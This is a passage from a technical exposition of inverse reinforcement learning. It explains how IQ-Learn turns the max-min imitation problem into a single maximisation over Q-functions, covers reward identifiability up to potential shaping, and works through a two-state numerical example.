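The version of the inverse operator without entropy uses an ordinary maximum where T* uses log-sum-exp. It pairs the solutions of imitation learning one-to-one with those of inverse reinforcement learning, provided both problems are defined in terms of the set of best actions in each state rather than a single action.

A related substitution came from a different problem, estimating how often a policy would visit each state-action pair from data that other policies collected. The objective in *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) contains the average of an unknown function x(s,a) under the new policy, for which there are no samples. The method writes x as

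x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ·E[ν(s',a')]

where a' comes from the new policy. Along a trajectory the discounted ν terms cancel in pairs, which leaves (1−γ) times the average of ν at the start. This is T^π without its entropy term. Here, though, x ends up as a ratio of visit frequencies, and no reward is involved. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2020) carried the substitution over to imitation in ValueDICE, for one particular distance, the KL divergence.

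### What IQ-Learn added

Garg and colleagues did not claim the inversion as new. They credit Dvijotham and Todorov, and Piot and colleagues, with a similar inverse operator, and their cancellation along trajectories follows DualDICE. Geist co-wrote IQ-Learn and both classification papers by Piot and colleagues.

IQ-Learn's contribution was to use the map as a change of variables inside the max-min problem, while keeping a convex penalty on the reward. Cascaded Supervised IRL and Dvijotham and Todorov's method first fit a value function, then convert it into a reward. IQ-Learn instead writes the reward in terms of Q in the objective itself. The best policy is the softmax of Q, so the problem reduces to a single maximisation over Q. ValueDICE has no entropy bonus and therefore lacks this formula for the policy. It trains its policy and Q-function against each other.

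The closest predecessor is probably the penalised classifier of Piot and colleagues, which also trains one function and penalises the implied reward. Garg and colleagues list it as a special case of their framework. They connected objectives of this kind to a distance between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures, and showed that changing the penalty changes the distance. Their method adds fewer than 15 lines to existing code for soft Q-learning or, for continuous actions, soft actor-critic.

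### Replacing entropy with another regularizer

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent maximise reward minus Ω(π(·|s)), where Ω is any strongly convex function of the action probabilities, meaning one that curves upward at least as fast as some parabola. The soft value becomes the convex conjugate of Ω:

Ω*(Q(s,·)) = max over p of [ Σ_a p_a·Q(s,a) − Ω(p) ]

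Negative entropy, Ω(p) = Σ p_a·log p_a, gives log-sum-exp. For any other Ω the inverse operator has the same form as before:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[Ω*(Q(s',·))]

This map is also one-to-one. For any fixed p, raising every Q-value by Δ raises the bracket by exactly Δ, because the probabilities sum to 1, and raising only some Q-values can't lower it. The same is true of Ω*, which is the maximum of the bracket over p. So if two lists of action values differ by at most Δ for each action, their conjugates also differ by at most Δ. The proof that T* is one-to-one used no other property of log-sum-exp, so the same proof works here.

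The requirement is even weaker for a fixed policy. Ω(π(·|s)) is then a fixed number for each state, so any finite Ω, convex or not, gives an affine map with an inverse.

Geist and colleagues gave this inversion in an appendix two years before IQ-Learn, and remarked that it was not very practical. (Their formula prints s in one place where the next state s' belongs. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it correctly.)

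A common alternative to entropy is the KL divergence from a reference policy. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) gives its conjugate, which at weight 1 is log Σ_a p_ref(a)·exp Q(s,a). With a uniform reference policy, this is the usual soft value minus log |A|, so the same Q-function gives rewards that are all higher by γ·log |A|. The policy is still the softmax of Q.

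The economists' models fit the same pattern even when the shocks aren't Gumbel. For any single draw of the shocks, the maximum of Q(s,a) + ε_a over actions is convex in Q, and it changes by at most Δ if no Q-value changes by more than Δ. Averaging over draws preserves both properties, so every shock distribution with a finite mean gives a one-to-one map between rewards and Q-functions.

### What the hard maximum lacks

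When Ω = 0, the conjugate is the ordinary maximum. Zero is not strongly convex, but the argument about Δ doesn't use strong convexity, so the hard-maximum operator of Piot and colleagues is also one-to-one. The inversion therefore doesn't need entropy or any other regularizer.

Under the hard maximum, a Q-function doesn't always determine a single optimal policy. If Q is 0 everywhere, the reward is 0 everywhere and every policy is optimal. Geist and colleagues point out that with entropy, only the uniform policy is optimal for that reward. The hard maximum also causes a problem when there are no ties. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0.999, the optimal policy always takes the first, and it switches completely when the values swap. A learner that adjusts Q by small gradient steps therefore gets no signal from the policy until a swap happens.

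Strong convexity removes these problems. It guarantees that exactly one p attains the maximum in Ω*, that this p is the gradient of Ω* at Q(s,·), and that it changes at a bounded rate as Q changes. Entropy is one way to get such a policy, and its formula is simple.

### Tsallis entropy as an alternative

Another strongly convex choice is Ω(p) = ½(Σ p_a² − 1), the negative of a Tsallis entropy. The maximisation in Ω* is now quadratic. For actions with positive probability, the first-order condition is Q(s,a) − p_a − τ = 0, where τ is the multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. The best policy, called sparsemax, is

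π(a|s) = max(Q(s,a) − τ, 0)

When the values of two actions differ by d, the better one gets probability (1 + d)/2 if d is below 1, and probability 1 otherwise.

Raising the value of R in x from 0 to 0.6 in the previous section's two-state example shows how the choice of regularizer affects the reward. As before, L leads to x, R leads to y, and γ = 0.5. Under Tsallis entropy, τ is 0.3 in x, so the agent takes L with probability 0.7 and R with probability 0.3. The value of x is 0.88 − ½(0.49 + 0.09) + ½ = 1.09. In y, the action values differ by 2, so the agent always takes R and the value of y is 2.

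| | Q | Reward, Shannon entropy | Reward, Tsallis entropy | Reward, hard maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, L | 1 | 0.243 | 0.455 | 0.5 |
| x, R | 0.6 | −0.463 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| y, L | 0 | −0.757 | −0.545 | −0.5 |
| y, R | 2 | 0.937 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of L in x | | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Probability of R in y | | 88% | 100% | 100% |

The rewards in all three columns come from the same Q-function, so a reward recovered this way depends on the regularizer as well as the transition probabilities.

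Random shocks can also produce the Tsallis numbers. If L in state x receives a shock drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and R receives none, the agent prefers L 70% of the time and the expected value of its choice is 1.09, exactly as in the regularized problem.

Sparsemax can give an action zero probability at a finite Q-value, so unlike softmax, it can reproduce demonstrations in which the expert never takes some action. But a sparsemax policy carries less information about Q. For two actions that the agent does take, the difference in probability equals the difference in value, which is 0.4 in state x. In state y, where the agent always takes R, we can infer only that R is worth at least 1 more than L. We could recover the exact gap of 2 from a softmax policy.

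Jeon and colleagues set Q(s,·) to the gradient of Ω at the expert's policy, so they don't have to solve for Q. Their reward is then Q(s,a) − Ω*(Q(s,·)), which requires no transition probabilities. For Shannon entropy, this reward is log π_E(a|s). For the Tsallis policy in the table, it is −0.09 for L and −0.49 for R in state x, and −1 for L and 0 for R in state y. The −1 comes from using the smallest gap between the two Q-values at which the policy never chooses L. Under this reward, the agent's regularized problem amounts to staying close to the expert's policy in every state it visits, and Ω determines how closeness is measured.

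Regularizers also differ in how much reward the agent can lose. Geist and colleagues show that, compared with the best unregularized policy, the loss is at most the range of Ω divided by 1 − γ. With four actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is 138.6 for Shannon entropy and 37.5 for this Tsallis entropy.

Tsallis entropy is a family of entropies with a parameter q. Shannon entropy is the limit as q goes to 1, and sparsemax corresponds to q = 2. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues knew of closed-form links between Q and the policy only for q = 1, 2 and infinity. For other values of q, computing Ω* requires a separate one-dimensional search in each state for the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so the inverse operator still needs no iteration over future states.

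## If the map is one-to-one, why do demonstrations not fix the reward?

A reward and its soft Q-function determine each other, but demonstrations only show which actions the expert takes in each state. Even unlimited data therefore reveal only the expert's policy, which is the softmax of the soft Q-function. Many soft Q-functions have the same softmax, and each has a different reward.

### Raising every action in a state by the same amount

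Choose any number c(s) for each state and add it to the Q-values of all actions there. The factor exp(c(s)) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax, so the policy stays the same:

exp(Q(s,a) + c(s)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b) + c(s)) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

The soft value V*(s) also rises by c(s), so the inverse operator gives the new Q-function the reward

(T*(Q + c))(s,a) = (T*Q)(s,a) + c(s) − γ·E[c(s')]

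This change to the reward is called potential shaping. It subtracts γ·c(s') from the reward for a move to s' and adds c(s') one step later. The added term is γ·c(s') after discounting, so the two cancel.

In the two-state example, setting c(x) = 1 and c(y) = 0 changes the rewards for L and R to 0.843 and −0.063 in x, and to −1.157 and 0.937 in y. The policy stays the same, even though the reward for moving from x to y rises from −1.063 to −0.063.

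Adding a function of the state to Q is the only change that preserves the policy. If Q1 and Q2 have the same softmax policy π, then Q1 − V1 and Q2 − V2 both equal log π, so Q1 − Q2 = V1 − V2, which depends only on the state.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π the best policy with v as its soft value. That reward is log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s')], the same form that Belomestny and colleagues give. The proof is short with the inverse operator. The function Q = log π + v has π as its softmax and, because the probabilities sum to 1, v as its log-sum-exp. T* then assigns Q a single reward.

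Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward has n·k entries, but a policy has only n·(k−1) independent probabilities because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. The two-state example has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers are undetermined.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, for problems with a last step. In these problems, rewards are identifiable up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on sets that the expert visits with probability zero.

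Potential shaping predates these results. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, from 1999, studied which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policy in reinforcement learning without an entropy bonus. In that setting, multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the optimal policy. With an entropy bonus of fixed weight, it changes the optimal policy, because doubling the rewards, for example, makes the softmax put more probability on the best actions. Entropy therefore removes the ambiguity of scale but not that of shaping.

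### Why the objective can't tell equivalent rewards apart

The discounted c terms cancel in pairs along a trajectory, as the ν terms do in DualDICE, so every policy π satisfies

E_π[c(s) − γ·c(s')] = (1−γ)·E[c(s0)]

The right-hand side does not depend on π, so shaping raises the expert's average reward and every other policy's by the same amount. In the max-min objective without its penalty, E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π), the two increases cancel.

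Kang makes the same calculation for IQ-Learn, where the best policy has already replaced π. The objective without its penalty is E_expert[r] − (1−γ)·E[V*(s0)]. Applying the identity with V* in place of c turns this into

E_expert[Q(s,a) − V*(s)] = E_expert[log π_Q(a|s)]

This is the average log-probability that the softmax of Q gives to the expert's actions, so it depends on Q only through the policy. Suppose the expert in the two-state example follows the softmax policy and always starts in x. The expert's average reward is 0.116 under the original reward, and half the soft value of x is 0.657. After the shift these become 0.616 and 1.157, but the difference is −0.540 in both cases.

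Only the penalty ψ distinguishes between equivalent rewards. A common choice is the average squared reward on expert data, which is lower for the original reward (0.474) than for the shifted one (0.601), but lower still for other rewards. The table gives the reward that minimizes this penalty among all those that reproduce the expert's policy exactly. With a light penalty, the learned reward approaches this one, and a heavy penalty also distorts the policy.

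| Reward | V*(x) | V*(y) | x, L | x, R | y, L | y, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.313 | 2.127 | 0.343 | −1.063 | −0.657 | 0.937 |
| Shifted by c | 2.313 | 2.127 | 0.843 | −0.063 | −1.157 | 0.937 |
| log π | 0 | 0 | −0.313 | −1.313 | −2.127 | −0.127 |
| Smallest square, expert starts in x | 1.080 | 0.393 | 0.227 | −0.430 | −2.274 | 0.070 |
| Smallest square, expert starts in y | −0.379 | 0.768 | −0.503 | −2.076 | −1.170 | 0.257 |

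The last two rows have the same expert, environment and true reward and differ only in where the demonstrations begin, yet the recovered reward for L in x changes from 0.227 to −0.503. The penalty weights each squared reward by how often the expert collects it, so a large negative reward for a rare action adds little to the penalty. When the expert starts in x, L in y makes up only 2% of the data and gets a reward of −2.274.

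More demonstrations would only reproduce these numbers more precisely. Kang therefore calls the selection a preference of the penalty, not statistical identification of the true reward. The selection would count as evidence only if we had an independent reason to expect the true reward to have a small average square on the expert's data.

Other rules for selecting a reward are also conventions. Belomestny and colleagues deliberately use least squares to define one canonical reward for each policy. They weight the squares by the expert's long-run distribution, which removes the dependence on the starting state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards. In the two-state example, a sparse reward of zero for staying put, −0.81 for moving from x to y, and −2.19 for moving back explains the behaviour as well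 as any row of the table. If we knew that only moving is penalised, a preference for zeros would be informative, but we can't learn that from the demonstrations.

### One known reward per state

Hotz and Miller's inversion left the same gap, and economists usually fill it by assuming that the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, is already known. Write a_s for the anchor action and g(s) for its reward. The softmax and the soft Bellman equation give two expressions for its Q-value:

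Q(s,a_s) = V*(s) + log π(a_s|s)

Q(s,a_s) = g(s) + γ·E[V*(s')]

Setting them equal gives

V*(s) = g(s) − log π(a_s|s) + γ·E[V*(s')], where s' follows the anchor action

The only unknown in this equation is V*. The equation is a linear Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action, so it has exactly one bounded solution when γ is below 1. Adding log π(a|s) to the resulting V*(s), the missing number for each state, gives every Q-value, and applying the inverse operator to those Q-values gives every reward.

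Suppose we know that L earns 0.343 in x and −0.657 in y. In x, L leads back to x, so V*(x) = 0.343 + 0.313 + 0.5·V*(x), which gives V*(x) = 1.313. In y, L leads to x, so V*(y) = −0.657 + 2.127 + 0.5 × 1.313 = 2.127. These are the original soft values, so we also recover the correct rewards for R, −1.063 in x and 0.937 in y.

If we had wrongly assumed that L earns zero in both states, the same steps would have given R rewards of −1.907 and 1.093, and the policy would still have matched perfectly. We can't detect a wrong anchor from the data, because every choice of g is compatible with every policy. Unlike a penalty, an anchor is a claim about a particular reward, and someone may have grounds for it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that economic models often use a status-quo or outside option, such as doing nothing, and that the anchor can differ from state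 to state.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows what a researcher must assume in a two-period model with a general distribution of shocks. The data determine the remaining rewards once the researcher fixes the discount factor, the shock distribution, and the current and future value of one reference action. Changing any of these gives different rewards that fit the data equally well. The researcher must fix the discount factor because there is always a reward under which the agent need not look ahead, as in the log π row of the table.

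They also showed that a final date, or an absorbing state that the agent can never leave, doesn't solve the problem. Even if the values at the end are known, the reference action needs a known value in every earlier period.

### How recent estimators fix the level

Kang describes GLADIUS, an estimator that searches over Q directly, as IQ-Learn does, but includes an anchor. Its objective, which contains no unknown reward, combines the log-likelihood of the expert's actions with the squared error in the anchor's Bellman equation. The likelihood determines the differences in Q between actions within each state, and the anchor term determines the level.

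In 2025, van der Laan and colleagues generalised the anchor by requiring the average reward in every state to be zero, Σ_a μ(a|s)·r(s,a) = 0, under a reference policy μ that the researcher chooses. If μ always picks one action, this is a zero-reward anchor. If μ is uniform, the rewards in each state sum to zero, which in the two-state example gives rewards of ±0.578 in x and ±0.922 in y. Their method starts from log π, which a standard classifier can estimate, then solves a linear equation for the shift c that meets the requirement. The number of regressions this takes grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

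Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) let the average equal any known function g(s), which a researcher could estimate from a separate dataset that records rewards. They also derive confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the resulting reward.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, face the same gap with continuous actions. They first train a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise. From it they get the slope of log π with respect to the action, which is also the slope of Q up to a known correction. An offset b(s) doesn't vary with the action, so this step leaves it undetermined. They fit b(s) by penalising the squared reward that the inverse operator implies, with a smaller penalty on b itself, and by pushing Q to zero in absorbing states. This last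 condition sets the level of Q in the absorbing states, but by Magnac and Thesmar's argument it doesn't fix the level elsewhere, so the level there depends on the penalty.

Chen and colleagues found that leaving out the offset worsened results on all the maze, kitchen and manipulation tasks they tested. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in theory, but their method clips large rewards, which a badly chosen offset can produce. Shaping is also harmless only if c is zero where an episode ends, because otherwise the amount subtracted on the last move is never added back. A good offset can therefore make a reward easier to use without bringing it closer to the true reward.

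### When the missing numbers matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists which changes to a reward leave various derived quantities unchanged, so a reader can check whether an ambiguity affects a given use. The ambiguity from shaping does not affect comparisons between two policies in the original environment. Shaping adds the same (1−γ)·E[c(s0)] to the average reward of both, so the difference between them does not change. Starting from x, always choosing L beats always choosing R by 0.41 under every reward in the table. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this invariance in general and use log π in place of the unknown reward for such comparisons.

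The original and shifted rewards can give different predictions when conditions change. If γ falls to 0 in the two-state example, the agent ignores the future and chooses by the softmax of the immediate rewards. It would then choose L in state x 80% of the time under the original reward and 71% under the shifted one.

If we can observe the agent under both conditions, the same disagreement lets us recover more of the reward. An 80% share for L at γ = 0 means that L's reward in x is 1.41 higher than R's. At γ = 0.5 the Q-values differ by only 1. Half of V*(x) − V*(y) must account for the change, so V*(x) is 0.81 below V*(y). Only one constant remains unknown, and it affects no decision.

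Cao and colleagues prove that an expert's policies under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, generally determine the reward up to a constant, provided the two problems differ enough. If the problems are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

A deadline can also reduce the ambiguity if the reward doesn't change over time, because an agent near the end looks fewer steps ahead. In the two-state example, two steps are enough for this when the agent starts in x and nothing follows the second step. If the reward can vary with time, the full ambiguity remains.

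Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant, but according to Kang this also requires deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected set of states, and training that reaches its exact optimum. Unlike an anchor, this restriction can conflict with the data. If the rewards in the two-state example depended only on the state, the policy in x would require V*(x) − V*(y) to be 2, and the policy in y would require it to be −4.

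## How does the max-min problem become one maximisation over Q?

Demonstrations leave the reward undetermined, but the max-min problem has a definite answer once it includes a suitable penalty. IQ-Learn finds this answer by searching over Q-functions alone. Garg and colleagues restrict the penalty to an average over expert data, ψ(r) = E_expert[r − φ(r)], where φ is a concave function. Part of the penalty then cancels the expert's reward, and the objective becomes

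L(π, r) = E_expert[φ(r)] − E_π[r] − H(π)

With no penalty, φ(x) = x. A penalty on squared rewards gives φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where a larger α means a weaker penalty.

The last two terms take a lot of computation to estimate because they depend on which states the learner visits. The same cancellation that underlies potential shaping reduces them to a term evaluated only at the starting state.

### The telescoping identity

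For any function V of the state and the occupancy measure ρ of any policy, the identity is

E_ρ[V(s) − γ·V(s')] = (1−γ)·E[V(s0)]

To prove it, write the left side as a sum over time steps:

(1−γ)·Σ_t γ^t·E[V(s_t)] − (1−γ)·Σ_t γ^(t+1)·E[V(s_(t+1))]

The second sum contains every term of the first except the one for t = 0, so subtracting it leaves only (1−γ)·E[V(s0)]. The identity also follows from the balance equations for occupancy measures. Multiplying each state's equation by V(s) and summing over states gives E_ρ[V(s)] = (1−γ)·E[V(s0)] + γ·E_ρ[V(s')].

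In the two-state example, the soft values are 1.313 in x and 2.127 in y. With V set to these values, an agent that starts in x and always chooses L stays in x, so the left side is 1.313 − 0.5 × 1.313 = 0.657. An agent that starts in x and always chooses R spends half its discounted time in each state, so V averages 1.720. It always moves to y, so the left side is 1.720 − 0.5 × 2.127 = 0.657 again. The results match because the left side depends only on where the agents start, not on which states they visit afterwards.

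### IQ-Learn's derivation

Garg and colleagues first replace the reward by T^πQ, which is possible because each reward corresponds to exactly one Q for a fixed policy. This defines a new objective:

J(π, Q) = E_expert[φ(T^πQ)] − E_π[T^πQ] − H(π)

The learner's reward and entropy combine into a single expectation:

E_π[T^πQ] + H(π) = E_π[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − γ·V^π(s')]

The actions in this expectation come from π, so the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) in each state is V^π(s), by definition. The right side is therefore E_π[V^π(s) − γ·V^π(s')], and the telescoping identity reduces it to (1−γ)·E[V^π(s0)]. The objective is now

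J(π, Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γ·E[V^π(s')])] − (1−γ)·E[V^π(s0)]

No expectation over the learner's trajectories remains. The policy appears only through V^π.

That makes the minimisation over π easy. Recall that V^π(s) equals log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) minus the KL divergence from π to the softmax of Q in state s. Moving π away from the softmax therefore lowers V^π, which increases J through both terms. The implied rewards on expert data rise, so the first term can't fall as long as φ is non-decreasing, and the second term subtracts less. J is smallest when the KL divergence is zero, which means that π is the softmax of Q. (The squared penalty's φ increases only up to x = 2α, so the argument needs a repair for larger rewards.)

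In states that the expert never reaches, the choice of π doesn't affect J at all, and the softmax is just one of many minimisers there. Substituting it everywhere replaces V^π by the log-sum-exp V* and leaves a function of Q alone:

J*(Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γ·E[V*(s')])] − (1−γ)·E[V*(s0)]

### Why the moving reward does no harm

This derivation has a gap. Inverse reinforcement learning fixes a reward and then looks for the best policy under it. The minimisation above instead fixes Q, so the reward T^πQ changes with the policy. Maximising the result over Q could in principle solve a different problem.

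The table shows the difference in the two-state example, for an expert who starts in x and follows the softmax of Q. It uses the squared penalty with α = 1. The reward changes with the policy in the middle column and is fixed at T*Q in the last column.

| Policy | J(π, Q) | L(π, T*Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax of Q | −0.659 | −0.659 |
| Coin toss | −0.481 | −0.460 |
| Always L | −0.084 | −0.346 |

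The two functions have the same minimum at the same policy, though their values differ at other policies. Garg and colleagues prove that this shared minimum is enough to preserve the solution of the original problem. That solution is a saddle point, which is a policy and a reward such that the policy is the best one for the reward and the reward maximises L for that policy.

Suppose the minimisation over π is the outer problem. For each fixed π, T^π maps exactly one Q to each reward, so maximising over Q gives the same value as maximising over rewards. The outer minimisation over π is therefore unchanged.

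Now suppose the maximisation over Q comes last. The minimising policy for a given Q is its softmax π_Q, and there T^πQ equals T*Q. The softmax is also the best policy for the fixed reward T*Q. These facts give

min over π of J(π, Q) = J(π_Q, Q) = L(π_Q, T*Q) = min over π of L(π, T*Q)

Since T* also maps exactly one Q to each reward, maximising the right side over Q is the same as maximising it over rewards. L has the same value whether the maximisation or the minimisation comes first, so J does too. The saddle point of L corresponds to a saddle point of J with the same policy and reward.

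This also explains why Garg and colleagues can say that the best policy for a given Q solves the reinforcement learning problem with reward T^πQ, even though that reward itself depends on the policy. When π is the softmax of Q, π is optimal for the reward T^πQ.

### A shorter derivation

We can avoid the moving reward by minimising over the policy before introducing Q. Fix a reward r, and let Q be its optimal soft Q-function, with soft value V* and softmax policy π_Q. As before, r(s,a) = log π_Q(a|s) + V*(s) − γ·E[V*(s')], so for any policy π,

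E_π[r] + H(π) = E_π[V*(s) − γ·V*(s')] − E_π[log π(a|s) − log π_Q(a|s)]

The telescoping identity turns the first expectation into (1−γ)·E[V*(s0)]. The second is the average KL divergence from π to π_Q over the states that π visits. It is zero when π = π_Q and never negative, so the best policy earns exactly (1−γ)·E[V*(s0)] in reward plus entropy. The max-min problem becomes

max over r: E_expert[φ(r)] − (1−γ)·E[V*_r(s0)]

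where the subscript is a reminder that V* depends on r, and computing it normally takes soft value iteration. Setting r = T*Q removes that computation, because the soft value for this reward is log Σ_a exp Q(s,a). The objective is J*(Q) again.

This derivation never asks whether φ is non-decreasing. The term E_expert[φ(r)] doesn't contain π while r is fixed, so it can't affect the choice of policy. The same calculation also gives the exact cost of using the wrong policy:

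L(π, T*Q) = J*(Q) + average KL divergence from π to π_Q

For the coin toss in the table, the divergence is 0.120 in x and 0.434 in y. The coin-tossing agent spends three quarters of its discounted time in x, so the weighted average is 0.199, the gap between −0.659 and −0.460.

The shorter derivation also works for any other penalty ψ on the reward, and gives E_expert[T*Q] − (1−γ)·E[V*(s0)] − ψ(T*Q). The order of the steps can matter in practice. *SPRINQL* (2024), a method for learning from suboptimal as well as expert demonstrations, adds a reward regularizer to IQ-Learn's objective over Q and π. With this term, the softmax no longer solves the inner minimisation, and the saddle point may not be unique. If the penalty instead applies to T*Q, the softmax is always the right policy, but the resulting function of Q may still be hard to maximise.

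The max and the min can stay in their original order here. Swapping them, which the minimax theorem allows, is necessary only for interpreting J* as a measure of distance between the learner and the expert. *SequenceMatch* starts from such a distance, between generated texts and a dataset, so its derivation begins with the swap. It ends with the same J*, with a language model's logits as Q.

### Q as a set of prices

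In *Dual RL*, Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) derive IQ-Learn's objective without inverting a Bellman equation. They look for the occupancy measure closest to the expert's, subject to linear constraints that balance the flow into and out of each state-action pair. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier that weights any violation of it, and these multipliers are the Q-values. They set the reward to zero from the start. With a soft Bellman operator, their dual problem becomes IQ-Learn's.

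A similar calculation shows why the starting states have a term of their own in J*. For a fixed reward, the competitor chooses ρ to maximise reward plus entropy, subject to one balance equation per state. If V(s) is the multiplier for state s, the Lagrangian is

Σ ρ(s,a)·[r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + γ·E[V(s')] − V(s)] + (1−γ)·E[V(s0)]

where π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_b ρ(s,b). The slope with respect to ρ(s,a) is the expression in square brackets, so it must be zero at the optimum. This gives log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s')] − V(s), which is the softmax rule, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 makes V the log-sum-exp. Only the last term of the Lagrangian is left. V(s) is the price of a unit of discounted time that enters state s, and the starting distribution is the only outside source of such time.

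### What the objective rewards

In J*(Q), the first term is the average reward that Q implies for the expert's actions, after the penalty. The second term is the most any policy could earn under the same reward, including entropy.

Raising Q for an action the expert takes increases that action's implied reward. It also raises the soft value of the state, which strengthens the competitor if the agent can start there and lowers the implied reward of every action that leads there. These two effects prevent the search from inflating Q without limit. If Q rises by the same constant everywhere and there is no penalty, they exactly offset the direct increase in implied reward.

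The next table compares some Q-functions for the two-state example, with the same expert and penalty as before. The last column is the second column minus the third and fourth, apart from rounding.

| Q-function | Expert's reward | Penalty | (1−γ)·V*(x) | J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | −0.347 | 0.030 | 0.347 | −0.723 |
| log π_E | −0.540 | 0.135 | 0 | −0.675 |
| Original Q | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.657 | −0.659 |
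| Exact match with the smallest penalty | 0.000 | 0.048 | 0.540 | −0.588 |
| Maximiser of J* | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.549 | −0.574 |

The middle three rows all reproduce the expert's policy, and without the penalty all three would score −0.540. The maximiser's Q-values are 0.717 for L and −0.050 for R in x, and −1.078 for L and 0.306 for R in y. Its softmax chooses L in x 68% of the time and R in y 80% of the time, whereas the expert chooses them 73% and 88% of the time. The inverse operator turns the four Q-values into rewards of 0.168, −0.314, −1.627 and 0.041.

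The learned policy is more random than the expert because the objective includes an entropy bonus and only slightly penalises small departures from the expert. We can check the answer with the swapped problem, min over π of ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π). The learned policy has a distance of 0.025 and an entropy of 0.599, so the value is 0.025 − 0.599 = −0.574, which equals the maximum of J*.

### Where the competitor went

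Ho and Ermon describe the older nested algorithms as dual ascent, and J* is the same dual objective in different coordinates. Its value at any Q takes one pass through the states and actions, and so does its gradient. Write w(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a)·φ'(r(s,a)), the expert's occupancy reweighted by the slope of φ. The slope of J* in Q(s,a) is

w(s,a) − π_Q(a|s)·[(1−γ)·p0(s) + γ·Σ P(s|s',a')·w(s',a')]

with the sum over all s' and a'. Every quantity in this formula comes from the expert, the environment or the current Q. At Q = 0 in the two-state example, the slopes are 0.262 for L and −0.175 for R in x, and −0.087 for L and 0.087 for R in y. The first step therefore already raises the expert's preferred action in each state, with no simulation of the learner and no value iteration.

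The learner's occupancy returns only at the maximum. When all slopes are zero, w(s,a) is π_Q(a|s) times the flow into s, which is exactly the balance equation for an agent that follows π_Q. So w must be that agent's occupancy measure:

ρ_E(s,a)·φ'(r(s,a)) = ρ_π(s,a), with π = π_Q

Garg and colleagues obtain the same condition by maximising L over rewards for a fixed policy. Because φ is concave, any r that satisfies the condition is the best reward against π_Q, and π_Q is always the best policy for r = T*Q. Any Q where the gradient is zero therefore gives a saddle point of the original problem.

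With no penalty, φ' is 1 and the learner's occupancy equals the expert's. With the squared penalty and α = 1, φ'(r) = 1 − r/2. The reward for L in y is −1.627, so the learner spends 1.81 times as much of its discounted time on that pair as the expert does, 4.2% compared with 2.3%.

The telescoping identity alone would not have been enough to remove the adversary. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, use it in ValueDICE to eliminate the expectation over the learner's trajectories. Their objective is

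max over π, min over ν: log E_expert[exp(ν(s,a) − γ·E[ν(s',a')])] − (1−γ)·E[ν(s0,a0)]

where a' and a0 come from π. For a fixed ν, both terms favour the action with the lowest ν in each state, so the best policy jumps as it does under the hard maximum, and no smooth formula can take the place of the second player.

With continuous actions, the second network is needed again to approximate the softmax. *RIZE* (2025) also presents the problem as a maximisation over Q and a minimisation over π. In Garg and colleagues' version, the policy network takes soft actor-critic steps instead of following the gradient of J. These steps maximise the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s), which moves the policy towards the softmax of the current Q. If φ is non-decreasing, each step that raises V^π in every state also lowers J.

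### The transitions remain

J* still contains an expectation over next states, E[V*(s')]. This expectation sits inside φ, which matters when only sampled next states are available. Without a penalty, as Kang shows, J* is the average log-probability of the expert's actions and does not depend on next states. The transitions are then needed only to convert the finished Q-function into a reward. With a penalty, they also affect which policy is learned, because the penalty acts on rewards, which depend on next states.

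Text generation is the easiest case, since appending a token to a text has only one possible result. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, apply the reduction to language models without discounting or a reward penalty. There the sums over a text need no normalisation, so the factor 1−γ disappears, and J* becomes

J*(Q) = E_expert[Σ_t (Q(s_t,a_t) − V*(s_(t+1)))] − E[V*(s0)] = E_expert[Σ_t log π_Q(a_t|s_t)]

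The right side is the objective of supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a model on example answers. In the earlier two-step example, suppose the expert picks A and then the option with Q-value 1. The rewards are −0.313 and 1, and the soft value at the start is 1.313. The total reward minus that soft value is −0.626, which is the log of 0.73 × 0.73, the probability of making both choices.

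In their proof, Li and colleagues drop the learner's reward, arguing that the learner's occupancy equals the expert's at the saddle point. That justifies the formula only at the solution, and nearly all of training happens away from it. The telescoping identity justifies the formula throughout training, because it holds for every Q and every policy.

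## When is the resulting problem concave?

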